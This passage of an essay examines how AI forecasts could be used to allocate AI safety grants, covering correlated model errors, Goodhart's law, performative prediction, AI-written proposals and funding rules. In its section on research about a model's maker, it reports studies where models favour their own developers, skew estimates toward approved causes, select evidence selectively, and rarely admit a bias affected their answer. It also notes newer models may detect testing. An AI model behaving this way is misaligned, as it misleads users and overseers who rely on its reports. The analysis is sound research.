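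Three other 2026 studies measured errors on questions with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. Begin, Gho and colleagues, in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave small models quiz questions to bet on. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked open-weight models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. The last column of the table applies the formula to ten opinions in every case, although some studies used more or fewer.

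| Test | Correlation between errors | Ten such opinions count as |
|---|---|---|
| Spiro: three companies' models, world events | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, each with two sets of instructions | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Begin and colleagues: copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues: models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 |
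| Fortuna and Bertalanič: repeated answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič: answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.6 |

The tasks differ too much for exact comparisons between rows, and none involves research proposals. Still, running one model many times clearly adds little accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. Taking the median of several runs removes some random noise, but it doesn't correct any misunderstanding that the runs share.

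Funders who use models from different companies may still get similar errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. A more varied group helps only if the added models are also reasonably accurate. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of opinions, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

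Staff at the forecasting company Mantic reached a similar conclusion using actual forecasts (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*). On 113 Metaculus questions, they tried every combination of five forecasts from five models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate alone, but removing it reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. All the models used research gathered in advance, which probably made their forecasts more alike than if each had done its own searches. The differences in score were small, and the study gives no margins of error.

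Models agree less when the question is vague. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the scores that new models from OpenAI and Google gave to the same text. It reports a correlation of 0.92 in the main comparison but only 0.61 on another measure. Agreement may be closer to the lower figure when models judge whether a safety group has "substantively" built on someone's theory. FutureSearch's forecaster and Claude Code, for example, disagreed widely about the GPAI Policy Lab. Funders who used different forecasts might therefore make quite different grants, but if the differences are only noise, a lottery would provide the same variety for less money.

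People's forecasts also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) studied the models that research teams built to predict COVID-19 cases in the United States. Combining them gave a 34% improvement, when 97% would have been possible if their errors had been independent and unbiased. Grant reviewers may be an exception, since they often give the same proposal very different scores. This disagreement is a weakness in a single panel, but it gives a rejected applicant a better chance with the next panel.

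### What agreement proves

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a small test of whether forecasters agree. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and the author wanted to know the chance that the US infection rate would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's forecaster took five minutes, cost $8, and gave 7%. Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she interpreted an ambiguity in the question.

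The three forecasters may agree because they are all accurate. Many steps would have to succeed, including new drugs, regulatory approval and mass adoption, and any competent forecaster would notice that. They may also agree because they relied on the same information. FutureSearch's forecaster cited 212 sources and based its forecast partly on the project's own timetable and fifty years of failed attempts at a vaccine. The other two could easily have found the same facts. If the timetable was wrong, all three forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

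Suppose two forecasters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 85% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models.

A funder can get some idea of which explanation applies by comparing the forecasters' sources and the models they run on. Repeating the forecasts without the most important shared source would also show how much they depend on it.

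### Why a field should try several approaches

Even a perfectly accurate shared forecast could lead to poor results if every funder used it to pick the most promising approach. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray images are more likely to reveal it than building models by guesswork, so they all use X-rays. But beyond a certain point, extra chemists add almost nothing to the X-ray work, while a few of them could give model building a real chance.

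In Kitcher's first version, n groups working on an approach succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the highest chance the approach could ever have, and k measures how quickly extra effort pays off. He also assumes that at most one of the two approaches will work. If N groups are available, the best number to put on the better approach is

(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k.

Suppose there are ten groups, k is 0.3, and the two approaches have maximum chances of 50% and 20%. The formula gives 6.5 groups for the better approach. The chance of success is 48% if all ten groups work on the better approach, and 56% if seven work on it and three work on the other.

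Funders can make the right choice here by using the funding effect rather than the probability of success. An eighth group on the better approach adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of success, while a first group on the weaker approach adds 5.2. Funders could share a forecaster and still spread their money if they asked it what each grant would add to the work others were already funding. They would have to include one another's plans in the question and decide one at a time. If they all asked on the same day, the forecasts might lead them all to fund the same neglected approach.

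Concentrating effort on one approach is sometimes better than spreading it. In Kitcher's second version, an approach makes little progress until enough people work on it. The field should still divide if each approach needs fewer than half of the available groups to have its full chance of success, but if the better approach could use all of them, they should all work on it. Some AI safety experiments need a large team and a lot of computing power, so ten small grants might achieve less than one big one.

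The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how scientists learn from one another. The simulated scientists choose between two methods, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and switch if the other method looks better. If everyone sees all the results at once, a few unlucky ones can persuade the whole community to give up the better method. With fewer connections, someone is likely to keep using the better method long enough for better results to arrive. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a lecture on this work, concludes that quick access to information can lead scientists to abandon good theories too soon.

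A shared forecaster could have a similar effect on funders. After one disappointing paper, it might lower its forecasts for every project using the same approach, and all the funders would see the lower forecasts at the same time. But Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that mechanisms that preserve variety, such as slower communication, can also delay agreement on a theory that works. The size of Zollman's effect also depends heavily on the simulation's settings, and nobody knows which settings describe AI safety research.

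### Evidence on spreading research money

Studies of actual funding mostly compare what a few large grants achieve with what many small ones achieve. For *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they reviewed favoured spreading money more widely. Many of the empirical studies found that research performance stopped rising, or rose more slowly, as grants got larger.

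Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) examined Japanese public grants in life science and medicine since 1991. They counted how often researchers' papers contained "emerging keywords", terms associated with new and growing topics, before and after each grant. Researchers with larger grants produced more of these papers, but the smallest grants, under 5 million yen a year, produced the most per yen. Grant programmes that gave small sums to a wide range of researchers, including those without outstanding records, also did well by this measure.

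This evidence supports making smaller grants more directly than it supports funding varied ideas. A hundred small grants could all pay for the same approach, and one large institute could pursue ten different ones. Funders also don't assign grant sizes at random, so differences between researchers and fields may explain part of the results. Topics that later became popular score higher on the Japanese measure, so it would miss work that turned out to be right but never became popular.

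### Proposals written with AI

Language models may already be making proposals more alike, whether or not funders use them. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), Qian, Wen and colleagues studied this at NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic science in the US. Two large universities gave them about 5,700 confidential proposals from 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones. They also used the public summaries of about 131,000 funded projects. They estimated AI use from the wording of each summary, then measured how closely its content resembled projects the same agency had funded the year before.

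The main analysis compared projects by the same researcher, which rules out stable differences in ability or field as explanations. The table compares heavy AI use (the 75th percentile) with light use (the 25th percentile).

| Outcome | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 4 percentiles lower | About 5 percentiles lower |
| Chance of winning a grant | About 4 percentage points higher | No clear difference |
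| Papers published so far | About 5% more | No clear difference |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | No clear difference | No clear difference |

AI-assisted proposals were also less distinctive when submitted, so the agencies' choices can't explain the whole pattern. AI's writing style doesn't seem to explain all of it either. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries from 2021, the wording changed a lot but the measured distinctiveness hardly did.

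The study doesn't show that AI caused the change. Researchers may use AI more for routine proposals and write up unusual ideas themselves. The publication results cover only the first year or two of each grant, which is too early for many important papers to appear. The success rates also come from proposals at only two universities.

Even so, the NIH results show how a funder could mistake a narrower range of projects for a better one. AI-assisted proposals were somewhat more likely to win funding and led to slightly more papers, but the funded projects became more like last year's. If the funder also used a model forecast based on past successes, the forecast might favour the same kinds of proposals. Applicants who wrote with that forecast in mind would narrow the range further.

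### Funders who already think alike

AI safety may never have had the ten independent funders assumed in the calculations. Its funding is concentrated, and many funders already find projects through the same private networks. Weighted by their shares of Manifund's 2026 total, all the funders on the list are equivalent to about three funders of equal size (one divided by the sum of the squared shares). An outside forecaster could therefore add an opinion that these networks lack.

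This reply is partly right, and the earlier example shows when. Suppose the ten funders' judgements already have a correlation of 0.8, so that all ten reject the unusual project 57% of the time. Some of them then switch to a forecaster that also rejects it 70% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the network's.

| Funders who switch | Chance that all ten reject the project |
|---|---|
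| None | 57% |
| One | 40% |
| Five | 42% |
| All ten | 70% |

The first funder to switch to the forecaster provides almost all of the benefit. Each further switch makes things slightly worse, and if every funder switches, the project is worse off than it was under the old network.

The benefit also depends on the forecaster being independent of the network. Much of the public writing about AI safety projects comes from the people who run, fund or evaluate them, and a forecaster that searches the web will read it. The proposals in FutureSearch's trial also came from places where existing funders look. A forecaster could still widen the search, because forecasts are cheap enough for a funder to consider applicants whom nobody in the network knows.

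There is some evidence that AI forecasters will contradict the network. Astral Codex Ten also asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's forecaster gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%, although the author's movement had put a lot of money and effort into achieving one. The author kept hoping for the treaty, reasoning that the question was too different from those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves, and admitted that this was "a bad look". That reasoning may well be correct, but a funder who follows the forecaster only when it agrees with the network will get no variety from it.

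## How applicants respond to forecast milestones

If several funders use the same forecaster, every applicant has a reason to find out what raises its forecasts. Some of what applicants learn will improve their projects. For example, they might hire an engineer before applying. But often the simplest way to raise a forecast is to promise an easier milestone.

Suppose a research group could use the same grant for either of two plans. Plan A has an 80% chance of a result worth 1, and plan B has a 15% chance of a result worth 10. Their expected values are 0.8 and 1.5, so plan B is worth nearly twice as much. If the funder ranks proposals by probability of success, the group will write up plan A and never mention plan B.

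A funder who receives a risky proposal can still weigh its low chance of success against its value. Here the funder never receives the better plan, so that comparison can't be made, and the loss won't show up in the funder's records. If 100 groups face this choice and all write up plan A, about 80 will succeed, with a total value of 80, and the forecaster will look excellent. If they had all chosen plan B, only about 15 would have succeeded, but the total value would have been 150.

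A group determined to pursue plan B could instead name an easier milestone, such as posting a paper on its first experiments. This would harm the research less, but funders would then learn almost nothing from the forecast about whether plan B will work.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people are rewarded for doing well on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, three of which would affect a funder even if no applicant knew about the forecasts.

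Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse again, since choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in them. The 10 highest forecasts out of 200 will include some projects that the model overrated, perhaps because it found a flattering article. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest version to deal with, because a Bayesian adjustment can correct for it. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, the very highest scores can come with worse results. This risk applies to estimates of a project's value but not to probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

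In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases stops holding at the extremes. Among ordinary proposals, a higher forecast may indicate a more capable team. But the surest way to get a forecast of 98% is to propose work that is almost finished, so a funder who picks the highest forecasts may pay for results that would have appeared anyway. In FutureSearch's trial, the Tarbell Center had the highest forecast without a donation, 78%, but a funding effect of only 3 points.

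Causal Goodhart comes from the funder's own actions. Suppose AI companies more often adopt a project's methods when the team has a contact at the company, so the funder starts introducing every grantee to someone there. A contact is then no longer a sign that the company was interested in the work, because the funder arranged it. A forecaster that still treats contacts as evidence of interest will overestimate the chance of adoption, even though nobody has tried to mislead it.

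Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them to collect the reward. Similarly, two safety groups whose grants each require an outside group to build on their work could agree to build on each other's.

### Which milestones are costly to fake

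A milestone is hard to fake when it requires someone outside the project to give something up, and that person has no reason to do the applicant a favour. The usual milestones in AI safety vary a lot in how hard they are to fake, depending on their exact wording.

| Milestone | A cheap way to reach it | A version that is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in an official document | Reply to a consultation whose report lists every reply | The document adopts a specific recommendation and explains why |
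| Adoption by an AI company | A friendly employee tries the tool once and says so | The company describes a release decision that the tool changed |
| Benchmark score | Pick a favourable benchmark, or use a newer model | Outsiders test the same model with and without the method, on unpublished questions |
| Paper accepted | Submit to a less selective workshop | An independent group repeats the main result at its own expense |

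Harder milestones are also less likely to be met, so they lower the forecast. An applicant who volunteers one will look worse than a rival with an easy milestone, unless the funder sets the same standard for everyone. Harder milestones can be unfair to good work, too. A company may not disclose that it used a tool to make an important decision, and a new theory may have no results that anyone can replicate.

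Scores on safety benchmarks can rise because models become more capable in general, a long-standing problem with what look like the most objective of these milestones. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on a dozen standard tests, then measured how closely safety benchmarks tracked it. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, both then commonly used to measure alignment with human preferences. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting such general improvements as progress on safety.

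A grantee might promise to raise a model's score on such a benchmark by 10 points within two years. Switching to the next generation of models might be enough to achieve this. A good forecaster would then correctly give the milestone a high probability, but the funding would have almost no effect on whether the grantee reached it.

Later studies also found that safety benchmarks often disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks. Those that claimed to test the same capability ranked models in similar orders, but correlations between benchmarks sharing a safety label, such as "refusal" or "bias", were often near or below zero. An applicant who promises to improve "refusal" could therefore look for a benchmark on which the method happens to do well. The funder can prevent this by naming the benchmark in advance, but the applicant can then train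 a model specifically for that test.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several safety tests for AI agents on models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, measures how well a model can judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Its main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right. A program that calls every record unsafe scores 2π ÷ (1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge that share is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

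Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of 18 models on a science exam, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge. The AgentHarm score that Wang and colleagues used doesn't distinguish between refusing a task and failing at it, so a grantee might improve the score by making a model less competent. But after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. A benchmark can therefore be a reasonable milestone for a narrow claim, such as resistance to harmful requests, but not for "safety" in general.

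*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A capability test measures how well a model performs, but the model's safety also depends on who uses it and for what. GPT-5 knows far more than GPT-2 but could be less safe, because it could help with a weapon design that GPT-2 could never produce.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect a project after the applicant submits the proposal. A high published forecast may attract other donors, whose money then helps the project succeed, while a low one may end the project by driving away donors and staff.

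Researchers call this performative prediction. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave it a mathematical framework in 2020. In ordinary forecasting, a project has some chance of success, and the forecaster tries to find it. In performative prediction, the chance depends on the forecast. If q(p) is the project's chance of success after someone publishes the forecast p, the forecast is accurate when

p = q(p).

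More than one forecast may prove accurate once donors have responded to it. Suppose donors support a project only if its published forecast is at least 50%, and the project has a 70% chance of success with their support and a 20% chance without it. Forecasts of 70% and 20% would both be accurate, because the first would bring in the money and the second would keep it away. The forecaster in effect decides whether the project gets funded, and would have an equally good record either way.

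Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. If donors see a forecast of 70% and assume that somebody else will pay, the project may get nothing. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of drivers avoiding a road that is forecast to be busy. It also recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in the 1920s that such reactions made accurate economic forecasts impossible. Later scholars showed that an accurate forecast exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome.

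In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters can efficiently find well-calibrated forecasts even when people react abruptly to them, if the forecasts may include some randomness. He also proves that such forecasts can be useless. In an extreme case, every project's chance of success becomes whatever the forecaster says it is, so a forecaster who says 50% for every project would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell any two projects apart.

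A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts, so the forecaster's record looks better than its judgement deserves. A funder who checks only calibration could miss this. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which a measure drifts away from the thing it measures, and the funder may eventually notice that.

Asking for separate forecasts with and without the money, as FutureSearch did, removes much of the difficulty. In the example, the forecasts are 70% with the money and 20% without it, whatever donors do, so the funder can see that the project depends on support. The danger is greatest when someone publishes one number per project and readers treat it as a grade. Nobody appears to have measured whether published grant forecasts change what donors give. Funders could test this by publishing the forecasts for a random half of a group of projects.

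### Proposals written for a model

Applicants can already use software to write a proposal and revise it using a model's feedback. *FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a short research idea into a full application for a Chinese, American, European or Japanese funder. The system reads the funder's template, searches for at least 60 papers, plans the document and writes it section by section. A reviewing agent then scores the draft out of 10 and lists corrections. The system revises the draft until it scores at least 8 or reaches a limit of three rounds, or eight in the most thorough mode.

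Liu and colleagues tested FundingClaw on ten topics in AI and computing, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the proposals against a 78-item list. When the same model also wrote the proposals, FundingClaw's scored 69.2% and those from ResearchAgent, an earlier system adapted for the test, scored 45.2%. That gap overstates the progress because ResearchAgent was built to generate research ideas. FundingClaw scored 7 to 10 points higher than a simpler version of itself.

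Both systems started from the same ten ideas, so the extra points came from how they developed and presented them. Some of the improvement may be real, since a better plan can make a project more likely to succeed. But the score fell most when Liu and colleagues removed the step that builds the case for why the research matters, so a funder who treated the score as evidence about the project would be rewarding a persuasive introduction.

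The test did include a useful check for favouritism, in which three models each judged proposals written by all three.

| Judge | Written with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Written with GPT-5.5 | Written with DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 48.2% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74.2% | 52.6% | 71.2% |

All three judges ranked the writers in the same order, and GPT-5.5 gave its own proposals lower marks than the other two did. Liu and colleagues report that experienced applicants and reviewers gave scores close to the model's on most criteria. But no funder considered any of the proposals, and ten topics in one field are too few to show how the system would affect a real grant round.

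There is more evidence about research papers. According to *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by models and 49% of those written by people. The gap could partly reflect quality, but other experiments kept the research the same and changed only the writing. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), models rewrote 60 conference papers, and more scores rose than fell for each of three AI reviewers. The average similarity between papers also rose, from 0.497 to 0.529. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested 120 papers and found that low scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall. Some of that would probably happen even without rewriting if a reviewer scored the same papers twice. Combining several kinds of rewriting produced substantial gains with Claude Opus 4.8 but almost none with GPT-5.5.

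Some authors try to influence AI reviewers directly instead of just writing well. *Review Arcade* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to the whole review process, warning that AI reviews may stop reflecting a paper's quality once authors write for them, even if the reviews were accurate at first.

The reviewers in all these experiments read a document and scored it. An AI forecaster should be harder to sway with wording because it also searches for outside evidence, but no published study appears to have tested this on grant proposals. Applicants can write much of what the forecaster finds. In FutureSearch's comparison, Claude Code accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, which included some who didn't meet the criteria.

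Low prices help applicants as well as funders. At $3 per forecast, a group could test 20 versions of its proposal for $60 and submit the one with the highest forecast. Suppose the wording shifts the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points but has no effect on the project. The forecast for the submitted version would then be about 9 points too high on average, which is as large as the whole funding effect for the AI Futures Project in FutureSearch's trial.

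### Research about the model's maker

AI safety research often examines AI companies, for example by testing their models for dangerous behaviour or checking whether the companies keep their promises. If a funder asks a company's model to assess a proposal to investigate that company, the company has an interest in the answer. No one appears to have measured whether models favour their makers when assessing grant proposals, but researchers have measured this bias in similar tasks.

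Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories concerning those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. The table shows how much more favourable the models were towards their own maker, after adjusting for differences between stories and between models. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean total loyalty.

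| Company | Favouritism towards itself | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

At each of the four companies whose models showed a clear bias, the newest model tested was the least biased. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting when they are being tested. The study can't show whether the companies intended the bias.

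In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues tested a question closer to a grant forecast. They asked models for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a rival. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the probability.

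A model can also favour a company through its choice of evidence. In another test, a user with a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper suggests that people can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A grantmaker reading a forecast's rationale could not easily spot such a pattern, because each answer looks reasonable by itself.

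Models may also favour causes they approve of. Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an answer on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and an answer on the other side would send it to a bad one. Unbiased answers would send the money to the good cause half the time. Answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. The setup is artificial, and the instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own chat service often greatly reduced the bias. But a higher grant forecast can also send money to a project, so models might overrate projects whose aims they like.

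The effect of a model's bias on a grant would depend on how the funder uses the forecasts. If a model takes 5 percentage points off every forecast for a project that investigates the model's developer, the project will fall in a ranking by probability. The estimated effect of funding, which is the forecast with the grant minus the forecast without it, won't change because both forecasts drop by the same amount.

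Hiding names can reduce bias when the model doesn't need them for its task. Betley and colleagues had AI agents choose the best of four answers, all written by one model but labelled with different models' names. On one set of questions, Claude Code favoured answers labelled as Claude's, and OpenAI's Codex favoured those labelled as OpenAI's. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. An AI forecaster can't research a project without knowing which company it concerns, but a funder could compare forecasts from several companies' models, including one from a company the project doesn't examine. Finke and Casper suggest a similar precaution for journalists and researchers.

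### Making milestones harder to game

Funders can make this harder for applicants, though each method has a drawback. Many of the methods come from *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), a guide to designing measures that people can't easily exploit.

The simplest way to discourage applicants from tailoring proposals to the forecast questions is to keep the questions private. Applicants who know what the funder cares about, but not which outcome it will forecast, have to aim at the real goal. Manheim warns that secrets leak over repeated rounds as people see who gets rewarded. In a field as small and well connected as AI safety, that might not take long. A funder could instead write ten questions and draw two at random after the deadline, which would make it less worthwhile to prepare for any one of them. Applicants may find this unfair, and some of the questions will be a poor fit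 for a given project.

The funder and applicant could instead agree on milestones after the award. The applicant then has no reason to propose easy milestones to win the grant, and the funder can still track progress. But forecasts of those milestones come too late to help choose between proposals, and the applicant again has a reason to propose easy ones when the grant is up for renewal. As a compromise, Manheim suggests making the measures public from the start and having someone not directly involved set their weights afterwards.

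Forecasting several outcomes for each project would deal with plans A and B more directly. The funder could ask how likely each plan is to produce a result worth at least 1, and how likely it is to produce one worth at least 10. Plan A's answers would be 80% and 0%, and plan B's would be 15% and 15%. If the funder counts a result as 10 when it reaches the higher threshold and as 1 when it reaches only the lower one, plan A's expected value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and plan B's is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. The group would then have a reason to submit plan B. But someone other than the applicant would have to describe in advance what a result worth 10 would look like. Extra outcomes also add little protection if one trick satisfies them all. For example, three milestones that each require a citation are no safer than one if the same friendly group can supply every citation.

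Applicants also try to please human judges. Manheim notes that people who depend on others' ratings seek favour with their raters and try to look more productive than they are. Grant applicants already learn what a panel likes, and in a small field they may also know its members. A funder who rejects model forecasts because applicants will write for the model would return to human judges, who have the same problem.

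Funders can check for the influence of superficial details more easily in a model's forecast than in a panel's judgment. They can change the company's name or rewrite the introduction, run the forecast again and see whether the number changes, while a grantmaker who has read a proposal can't forget it before reading a new version. But applicants can run the same experiments before applying, and they could test 20 versions of a proposal on a model without being noticed, which they couldn't do with a grantmaker.

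## Ways to use forecasts in a funding decision

A funder has to choose the rule that turns forecasts into grants as carefully as it chooses the forecaster, because applicants adapt to the rule. The rule also determines how much reviewing time the forecasts save, which matters because reviewers have little time. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, each evaluator had about 30 hours for more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he spent longer than that, as in earlier rounds, and still felt short of time.

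The table compares six rules for a funder with 200 proposals and enough money for 40 equal grants. Forecasts for all 200 would cost about $600 at FutureSearch's price.

| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund in order of forecast | One forecast per proposal | The 40 highest | Almost no staff time | Slow decisions and personal favouritism | Easy milestones, no long shots |
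| Reject the lowest-rated after a human check | Forecasts, plus a short reading of the bottom 50 | A shorter list for full review | About 8 hours of checking | Exhausted reviewers | Hasty checks that repeat the model's mistakes |
| Show the forecast after a first judgement | The grantmaker's probability, then the model's | A revised judgement and a record of the change | Minutes per proposal | Anchoring on the model's number | Grantmakers who ignore the forecast |
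| Review again where model and grantmaker disagree | Two ratings per proposal | A list of disputed proposals | Up to dozens of extra reviews | Overlooked facts | No check on mistakes that both make |
| Reserve money for projects with one strong supporter | Each evaluator's own priorities | Grants that an average would reject | Full human review | Loss of unusual projects | Grants that other evaluators think harmful |
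| Draw lots in the middle band | Proposals sorted into fund, draw and reject | A random choice among close cases | A slightly lower expected success rate | False precision | More applications to read |

### Ranking and screening

Funding grants in order of forecast is the simplest rule, but it can produce a poor portfolio even if every forecast is accurate. It would reject the long shot in the five-grant example, and it also penalises work on new questions. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. There is no dataset or agreed measure of success, so the researcher might spend the first year on preparation. A second researcher proposes to study a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A forecaster would rightly give the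 second project better odds, but if funders always choose the project that is more ready, the first language will remain poorly studied because it lacks the earlier work that makes a project ready. A safety group investigating a risk that has no benchmark yet would have the same difficulty.

The rule makes more sense when the proposals are for the same result at similar cost, such as 50 proposals to repeat published experiments. For more varied proposals, the funder would at least have to rank them by the funding effect multiplied by the value of success.

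Screening requires less of the forecaster. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using a model's scores to find the weakest proposals for quick rejection. The "la Caixa" Foundation does this, with two experts checking. Thelwall and colleagues' results imply a correlation of about 0.39 between the model's ranking and reviewers' shared opinion. If that correlation held here and the scores were normally distributed, the model's bottom 50 would include about four of the 40 best proposals, compared with ten in a random 50.

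Suppose a reviewer as reliable as those in the UK study reads the 50 and rejects only those they also judge below average. That would eliminate about 30, including roughly one of the best 40. If the check takes ten minutes and a full review takes two hours, the funder saves about 52 hours out of 400. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer judges as well in ten minutes as in a full review and makes different mistakes from the model.

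### Using the forecast as a second opinion

A grantmaker can write down a probability and the main reasons for it before opening the forecast, then write down a second probability after reading it, to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Stanford Impact Labs staff similarly assessed proposals before seeing the AI reports.

The funder can also check whether the forecasts help by comparing grantmakers' estimates before and after they see them. If a grantmaker lowers a project's estimated chance of success from 60% to 50% after seeing a forecast of 30%, and the project fails, the squared gap between estimate and outcome falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Over many grants, the average change shows whether the revisions improved accuracy. Grantmakers might put less effort into their first estimate if they know a forecast is coming, so the software could withhold it for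 some proposals at random.

Sending every disagreement to another reviewer could create more work than it saves. The model in the UK study had a correlation of 0.19 with individual outside reviewers. With that correlation, if the model and a grantmaker each picked their top 40 of 200 proposals, the lists would share about 11, leaving about 58 that only one of them picked. Two human reviewers' lists would share about 12, so disagreement on this scale is normal. A funder could limit the extra reviews to the roughly seven proposals that the grantmaker wants to fund and the model puts in the bottom quarter.

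The second reviewer should look for the reason behind the disagreement instead of averaging the numbers. For example, the two forecasts for the GPAI Policy Lab differed partly because of a fact about its chief executive that a reviewer could check in minutes. Disagreements across applications can also reveal patterns, such as a grantmaker regularly rating unknown applicants lower than the model does. But if the model and the grantmaker both relied on an applicant's inflated figures, their forecasts would agree and nobody would review the application again.

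### How one supporter can carry a project

An average of opinions tends to eliminate projects that one evaluator loves and the others don't. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) avoids this with a numerical method called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The fund calls its evaluators recommenders. The method works as follows:

1. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how much good another dollar would do. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero at the point where more money would be useless.
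2. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much it values letting each of them direct another dollar.
3. Software allocates the money in small steps, such as $1,000. The recommenders take turns, and each step goes to the project where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good.
4. Money from one recommender moves a project further along everyone's curve, so the others may prefer to spend their turns elsewhere.
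5. The recommenders look at the simulated grants, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funder can then make final adjustments.

Suppose three recommenders each direct $50,000, and there are two projects, a steady one that can use $400,000 and an odd one that can use $200,000. The value of another dollar to each project falls linearly, reaching zero when the project has all the money it can use.

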